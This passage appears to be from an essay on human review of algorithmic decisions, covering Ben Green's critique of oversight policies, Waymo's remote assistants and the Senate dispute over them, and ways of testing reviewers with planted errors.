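Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, questions whether governments should rely on this kind of review at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, others stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches have the same two problems.

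People often cannot do what oversight policies require. They struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy, and they accept some bad advice and reject some good advice. Explaining the algorithm's output does not reliably solve this, and officials who are told they may overrule the algorithm will not necessarily do so in the right cases.

An algorithm can also change how people decide even if they don't think it is right. The Dutch draft cites an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen (2021), which found that people gave more weight to risk when they saw a risk score. A judge might disagree with a defendant's score but still start to put avoiding risk ahead of the harm of keeping someone in jail. Counting how often the judge overrides the score would miss this effect.

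Second, Green argues that the promise of human oversight makes a poor system seem acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame that official, even though they chose the system and set the official's working conditions.

This second argument holds even if reviewers catch some errors. Suppose an unreliable system would make 1,000 wrong decisions a year without review, and officials can catch 400 of them. Review is better than no review, but 600 people still suffer a wrong decision. If the agency adopted the system only because review was promised, the policy has led to 600 errors that the system would not otherwise have made. The old process would have made errors too, so the agency needs to compare the errors under each.

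The Uber case offers some support for Green's concern about legitimacy. The driver whom Uber had interviewed lost both the claim that the decision was automated and the related request for information about how the system worked. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, arguing that an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final choice. Under the court's interpretation, a company may have to explain less if it can show convincingly that a person took part.

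The final AI Act partly addresses this problem by giving people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions based on high-risk AI, even if a person made the final decision. This seems better, since someone who loses a job needs to know why, whether or not a manager approved the result.

### Can institutions make oversight work?

One reply to Green is that many failures of oversight come from bad working conditions, which employers can change. The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 briefing on human oversight, which describes the failures in Poland and Australia, supports much of Green's diagnosis, arguing that many common assumptions about reviewers are too optimistic. But it recommends practical measures developers and organisations can take to make oversight effective, rather than concluding that they should abandon it.

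The Dutch draft says an organisation can ask reviewers to judge cases before they see the algorithm's answer, or secretly include wrong outputs to see whether they notice. The organisation can also track complaints and change the process in response. The draft warns that monitoring may make reviewers afraid to disagree, so managers need to explain what they are measuring and avoid punishing every mistake.

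Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), suggests designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may fail too. Laux's proposals include collective decisions and limited terms for overseers. These could reduce dependence on one person's judgement, but colleagues may share the same blind spots, and each new overseer has to learn the system.

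Green partly agrees with this reply. Green's proposal would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review these justifications, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the system. Green therefore accepts that testing is useful, but wants it done before adoption, with the results affecting whether the agency may proceed.

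The four legal standards require reviewers to have authority and, in various forms, competence. Their main gap is that none requires an employer to show that its reviewers achieve a particular detection rate or wrong-override rate before it uses a system. A company could give its reviewers training, time and a working override button, and still not know whether the reviewers improve the decisions.

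Better staffing partly answers Green's first argument. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists caught far more of the wrong suggestions than inexperienced ones, but still missed more than half. When the algorithm is more accurate than any available reviewer, even good staff may add errors unless they have information it lacks.

Staffing does less to answer the second argument, because a reviewer who sees one case at a time may not be able to tell whether the system is fair overall. Suppose fraud software is wrong about 10% of the drivers it flags from one group and 5% from another. A reviewer who checked 50 flagged drivers from each group and caught every error would still have about a 22% chance of finding at least as many errors in the second group as in the first. The company could detect the difference much more reliably by combining thousands of cases.

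Even a reviewer who notices the pattern usually lacks the power to fix it. Uber's risk analysts could perhaps restore an account, but someone more senior would have to change the fraud rules or stop using customer ratings to block drivers. The Dutch draft says organisations should act on reviewers' feedback without making them responsible for overseeing the whole process. It also warns that a company can focus so much on the quality of human intervention that it overlooks whether the decision itself is unethical.

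Green's argument is strongest for public agencies whose systems people cannot avoid, such as those in welfare and criminal justice. An agency should be able to show that the algorithm and its reviewers together do better than a reasonable alternative, which may be an ordinary official with more time. If tests show they do not, a more senior reviewer may be worth trying, but the agency should not use the system on real cases until that reviewer passes the same tests.

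## How organisations choose and test reviewers

The Air Force, Cigna and Uber all had people supervise an automated system but did not publish how many errors those people caught. An employer that does not measure this has to choose reviewers on other grounds, such as availability, cost and who will take the blame for a mistake. Airports and British breast screening clinics have measured how many errors their reviewers catch for decades.

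### Labour supply, cost and existing jobs

Staff shortages can lead employers to drop requirements they once defended on principle. The Air Force let enlisted personnel fly drones when it ran short of pilots. British breast screening was short of radiologists, so hospitals trained radiographers, who take the images and are not doctors, to read mammograms as well.

Cost per review matters too. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A generalist who costs $5 a case catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs, so the employer pays $5,000 for 11 fewer errors, or about $455 each. A specialist who costs $50 a case catches 80%, with the same wrong-override rate. This prevents ten more errors for an extra $45,000, or $4,500 each. That is worth paying to prevent a missed cancer, but not to prevent the wrongful deletion of a holiday photo. But a company that does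 not pay for the harm its errors cause has little reason to hire the specialist in either case.

Organisations commonly save money on review by outsourcing it or by spending less time on each case. Social media companies send routine moderation to outside firms. Cigna kept using doctors, who are expensive, but cut their review time to about a second per claim.

Existing job categories also influence whom organisations choose as reviewers. A hospital already has a pay scale, insurance and a disciplinary procedure for physicians, so it can quickly add AI review to a physician's duties. It would have to create all of these for an "AI oversight specialist", even if the specialist would do the job better.

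### How professions compete for review work

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete for tasks. He called a profession's recognised right to do a kind of work its jurisdiction. Professions defend and extend this jurisdiction with abstract knowledge, which lets them redescribe new problems as ones they already treat. For example, psychiatrists took over much of the clergy's work with troubled people by describing those troubles as medical problems.

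Professions make these claims to lawmakers, to the public and in the workplace. Boundaries between professions are sharpest in law, but they blur at work because busy people hand tasks to whoever nearby can do them. A dispute may end with one profession in full control, with the work divided, or with one group supervising another, as physicians have often supervised nurses.

Checking an AI's output is new work that no profession clearly owns. A physician can call checking an AI diagnosis part of diagnosis, while an engineer can call it quality control. Utah's medical board wanted physicians to stay involved in prescription renewals, and American transport unions wanted drone coordinators to train like commercial pilots. Abbott's theory predicts that professions will claim this kind of work whether or not their members are the better reviewers. An employer should therefore test whether they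 are.

### Does licensing raise quality?

Economists have studied the effects of licensing by comparing places or periods with different rules. A White House report on occupational licensing (2015) reviewed 12 studies of quality and found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two. In nine of 11 studies of prices, stricter licensing was associated with higher prices. Chiara Farronato and colleagues later found that stricter licensing in an online market for home services was associated with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers.

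Customer satisfaction is a weak measure of safety, since a homeowner may be satisfied with wiring that is dangerous. Licensing can also save lives. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) studied American midwives between 1900 and 1940, when many had little formal training, and estimated that requiring a licence cut deaths among mothers by around 7%.

These findings are compatible if a licence mainly keeps out people who lack basic competence, because the first requirement can then do a lot of good while stricter ones mostly raise prices. None of these studies covered people who review AI.

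### The moral crumple zone

Employers may also want a reviewer who can take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the blamed person's expense.

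One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused crew stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors. Elish argued that years of automated flying had also left pilots with less practice at handling such an emergency.

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe is a less clear case. The safety driver had been watching a television show and could have braked. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. But before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in its test cars from two to one, which removed the colleague most likely to notice a distracted driver.

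A credential could make a reviewer a more convincing person to blame when an AI system fails, because the public expects a doctor or a pilot to know better. This gives an employer a reason to pay for the credential even if the reviewer has no time to use their expertise. One way to spot such a job is to compare the reviewer's power to change decisions with the penalties they face when a decision is wrong.

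### What Waymo's remote assistants can do

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When a car's software has low confidence about a situation, it can send a request to a human assistant in a remote operations centre. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of assistants on duty at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Each assistant waits in a shared pool and returns to it after answering a request, rather than watching particular cars.

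Waymo described the assistants' job in a letter of 17 February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with other companies' replies. The simplest requests are to check whether someone is still in the car or whether it needs cleaning. For harder ones, an assistant can suggest a path around an obstacle, which the car may reject. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers.

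Assistants cannot steer, brake or accelerate. Waymo also has an Event Response Team of senior assistants, all in the United States, who handle crashes, talk to the police and arrange towing. They have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get out of the way on a fast road, but as of that February, nobody had used it outside training. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo has since paused freeway rides in every market, after California barred it from freeways because its cars had entered work zones.

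The assistants are a hybrid of the usual kinds of reviewer. They are in the loop when a car stops and waits for their answer, because that answer may determine what the car does next. But a car can also proceed without them, and they do not monitor the cars as a reviewer on the loop would.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo says in its letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that those in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driving licence, speak English at an upper-intermediate level, and pass drug tests. They learn American road rules but do not need an American licence.

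Waymo's training includes lectures on the driving system, observation of other assistants, simulations that replay recorded events, and supervised work on live requests. Assistants must pass a separate test for each type of request, and the software blocks them from types they have not passed. They recertify every six months. If they make a mistake, they lose their certification immediately and must complete remedial training to regain it. Waymo measures correctness and handling time but gives no figures for either in its letter. The company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed an industry standard, but that does not show how often the assistants are right.

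### The Senate dispute over location and licences

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven driverless vehicle companies on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, he questioned Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who said that some of the company's remote assistants worked overseas. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, also raised concerns.

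*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, presents the critics' case most fully. Of the seven companies, only Waymo used overseas assistants or had a substantial share of assistants without an American licence. Markey's office argues that a foreign driving test is no substitute for an American one because road rules differ. It also warns that distance delays communication and that foreign laws may protect data less well. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

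The argument about delay is fairly weak. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. Markey's office cites 300 milliseconds as the danger level, but that figure comes from research on remote driving, and the office acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance. At 35 mph, a car travels about ten feet in the extra 0.1 seconds each way. It travels about 150 feet while an assistant in any location thinks for three seconds.

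A licence has a clearer purpose because it is evidence that an assistant knows what a flashing school bus means and has some experience of traffic. But a case in Austin, Texas, shows how little a licence can guarantee. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, the car sent an assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past without a crash.

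Markey's office asked whether this assistant had an American licence or had received outdated information over a slow connection. The NTSB places the assistant in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing did not cause this error. To answer correctly, the assistant only had to read the scene and did not need to know Texas law. A licence would not necessarily have prevented the error, since five other vehicles passed the same bus and their drivers presumably had licences.

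The case weakens Waymo's assurance that its cars can reject bad advice. The car had stopped correctly and then accepted a wrong answer, so the human review added an error. The case also bears on the moral crumple zone, in which people take the blame for failures of automated systems they had little control over. Waymo says that the car is always the driver, yet an assistant who makes a mistake loses their certification. So far, public blame has fallen on the company, and the NTSB has not determined the probable cause.

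The number of assistants may matter more than their licences in a large emergency. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds.

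California's new rules also require remote assistants to have training and a valid driving licence, but a foreign licence counts. In May 2026, a House of Representatives committee approved a stricter bill for trucks by 62 votes to 2. The bill would require remote assistants to have a licence to operate commercial vehicles and to be in the United States, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. A new committee would recommend limits on how many trucks one person may be responsible for, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Senator Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and promised a bill of his own (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

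The dispute is partly about jobs. The Blaze's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* reported that Markey complained at the hearing about work going "completely overseas". That is a legitimate political concern, but it doesn't help determine which assistants are more accurate. Overseas staff may have one advantage, because Manila is 15 or 16 hours ahead of California and assistants there can cover the American night during their own day.

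Waymo could settle much of the argument about competence using scenes it has already recorded. It could show the same scenes to assistants in the Philippines and the United States and publish how often each group was wrong on each type of request. If the Philippine group did worse on road rules, Waymo could require more training or send those requests to American staff.

### Domain experts and oversight specialists

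An employer can teach a domain expert about the system, or hire an oversight specialist and train them to spot its failures. Tesla leans towards domain experts. In a reply published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, it says it prefers candidates who have worked in ride-hailing or other driving jobs and know the local traffic laws, and requires them to have held an American licence for at least three years. Waymo's assistants are closer to oversight specialists, because they qualify mainly through tests on the requests that Waymo's cars send.

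The difference makes some sense. As a last resort, Tesla's operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, which takes driving skill, while Waymo's ordinary assistants only answer questions and suggest paths.

A licence is also an imperfect test of driving knowledge. Motional, another of the seven companies, employs a few assistants who cannot get an American licence because of a physical disability but may judge a traffic scene as well as licensed drivers.

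Domain experts who do not know the system may end up redoing its work. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used the AI's known strengths and weaknesses, or that focused on borderline grades. The researchers recorded how participants approached and experienced the task, so the study does not show which approach caught the most errors.

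| | Domain expert | Oversight specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to catch | A plausible answer that is wrong for this case | Corrupted data, familiar failure patterns, a sudden change in outputs |
| Likely to miss | A fault that appears only across many cases | An error that takes subject knowledge to recognise |
| Main training need | How this system fails | Enough of the subject to know when to escalate |
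| Main staffing problem | Scarce, and may find checking dull | No established credential or career |

The choice of reviewer also depends on how many AI systems an organisation uses. A hospital with 20 AI tools cannot expect every doctor to learn how each one fails, but one specialist could follow several. That specialist would not know cardiology, dermatology and oncology well enough to judge individual patients. A large hospital might therefore need the "team in the loop" that the Dutch data protection authority suggested, while a small clinic with one tool would probably do better to train its doctor.

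This comparison rests mostly on reasoning. A direct test would give both groups the same cases and the same training time, then measure how often each group detects errors and how often it wrongly overrides the AI, with separate results for errors that take subject knowledge to spot and errors that do not.

### Fake weapons and known cancers

Airports test their X-ray screeners on the job with a technique called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software displays a message that the threat was fake if the screener flags it, and reports a miss if they don't. Supervisors can then see each screener's detection rate on ordinary shifts, including when the screener is bored.

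The fake threats may also keep screeners alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Real bombs and errors in a good AI system are both far rarer than that.

British breast screening assesses the people who read mammograms with a separate test called PERFORMS. Readers regularly judge sets of 60 difficult mammograms whose outcomes the organisers already know. Everyone sees the same cases, so a clinic can compare its readers with others across the country and help those who do badly. The test measures false alarms as well as missed cancers.

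Researchers can also use PERFORMS to compare an AI with the people who might review it. In a 2023 study by Yan Chen and colleagues, 552 readers detected 90% of the cancers in two sets and correctly cleared 76% of the normal cases. A commercial AI, at its developer's recommended setting, detected 84% and cleared 89%. The difference in cancers detected could have been due to chance, but the difference in false alarms was statistically significant.

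More than a third of those readers were radiographers. In another 2023 study, Chen and colleagues examined about 1.4 million mammograms from routine screening and found that radiographers and radiologists detected cancers at similar rates. The radiographers were trained specifically for the task, and the screening programme monitored their results. Under those conditions, readers apparently didn't need a medical degree.

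### How many errors a test needs

A test can mislead simply because it is too short. If a reviewer's true detection rate is *d* and an employer wants to estimate it within a margin *m* at 95% confidence, the number of errors the reviewer must face is roughly

n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) / m².

The result is largest when *d* is 50%, so that is the safe assumption before testing. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 errors. If the system gets 5% of its cases wrong, the reviewer would have to judge about 1,920 ordinary cases to see that many errors. A margin of five points would require 384 errors and about 7,700 cases.

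Someone also has to establish the right answer in every ordinary case, or the errors the reviewer missed will stay hidden. Employers can avoid this work by planting errors, because they already know where those errors are.

The wrong-override rate needs a smaller margin of error, because a rise from 2% to 4% can be enough to make a useful reviewer harmful. Estimating a rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 correct outputs. A test made up mostly of errors would provide very little information about this rate.

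Choosing between two candidates is even harder. To have an 80% chance of telling a candidate who catches 60% of errors from one who catches 70%, an employer would have to show each of them about 360 errors. Few employers could do this for every applicant. They could more easily compare whole groups, such as nurses and doctors, and use individual tests to identify people who do very badly.

### Planted errors in EduPanel

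*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted errors to test people who reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten qualities without help. They then saw the AI's ratings, said how far they agreed with each and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale.

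The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct ratings. They disagreed with 55% of the errors that were four points out but only 29% of those that were two points out. If they had overridden the AI each time they disagreed, and replaced the errors among those ratings with correct ones, review would have reduced errors only if more than about 19% of the AI's ratings were wrong.

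The experts revised their own ratings in 21% of instances where they saw a planted error and 17% where the AI was right. Because they had already given these ratings, keeping them was often the right response to a planted error, so the low figure there is not necessarily a failure. Their reluctance to revise was a bigger problem when the AI was right and they were wrong.

The experiment therefore does not show whether the experts would have corrected the AI if its rating had stood by default, as an insurer's denial or a content removal often does. A test for this kind of review should record whether the reviewer changes the final decision, as well as whether they express doubt.

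### How test cases can mislead

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Dong and colleagues discarded eight of their 34 planted errors because experts did not clearly agree on the right rating or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. This made the scoring fairer, but it removed many of the cases where domain expertise would matter most. One video contained a real error, saying that DNA replication happens during the first stage of meiosis, a kind of cell division. The AI detected it, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A biology teacher might have been the only person to catch this error, even if they had done worse than the others on the planted ones.

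The reference answers used to test reviewers can also be wrong. A biopsy can confirm that a mammogram showed cancer, but no such test exists for the quality of a lesson or the meaning of a political joke. In the EduPanel study, one researcher set the reference ratings after seeing the AI's comments, which may have biased the ratings towards the AI. When the researchers used a human consensus as the reference instead, experts' apparent improvement with AI help shrank, although the detection results barely changed.

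Test conditions also change how people behave. David Gur and colleagues (2008) had nine radiologists reread mammograms in a laboratory after first reading them in the clinic, and the radiologists did better in the clinic. Other reviewers may do worse at work than in a test, because at work nobody has warned them to expect errors. Secretly planting errors on ordinary shifts helps, but too many would make the job unlike the real one. If a system errs on 5% of cases, planting an error in one case in 20 would supply 96 errors in 1,920 cases but roughly double the error rate that reviewers see. Planting one in 100 would raise that rate only to about 6%, but supplying 96 errors would then take 9,600 cases.

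A planted error must also never harm anyone. Airport software reveals the fake weapon before the passenger leaves, and a hospital would need an equally reliable way to withdraw a false diagnosis. For treatment decisions, old cases with known outcomes are usually safer than planted errors.

Passing such a test does not show that the whole process works. In 2015, undercover investigators carried fake weapons or explosives past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported. Some threats never appear on an X-ray screen, and when a screener does spot a threat, a colleague still has to search the right bag. An employer can test AI review in a similar way by sending a faulty case through from start to finish and checking whether the final decision changes.

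Tests go out of date when the system changes. A reviewer who has learned to catch last year's errors may overlook new ones and keep overriding outputs that are now correct. Employers should add newly discovered errors to the test after each major update and have independent experts recheck a random sample of real decisions. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors planted in the test but the sample suggests they catch only 40% of real ones, the employer needs a better test before it can tell which reviewers to keep.
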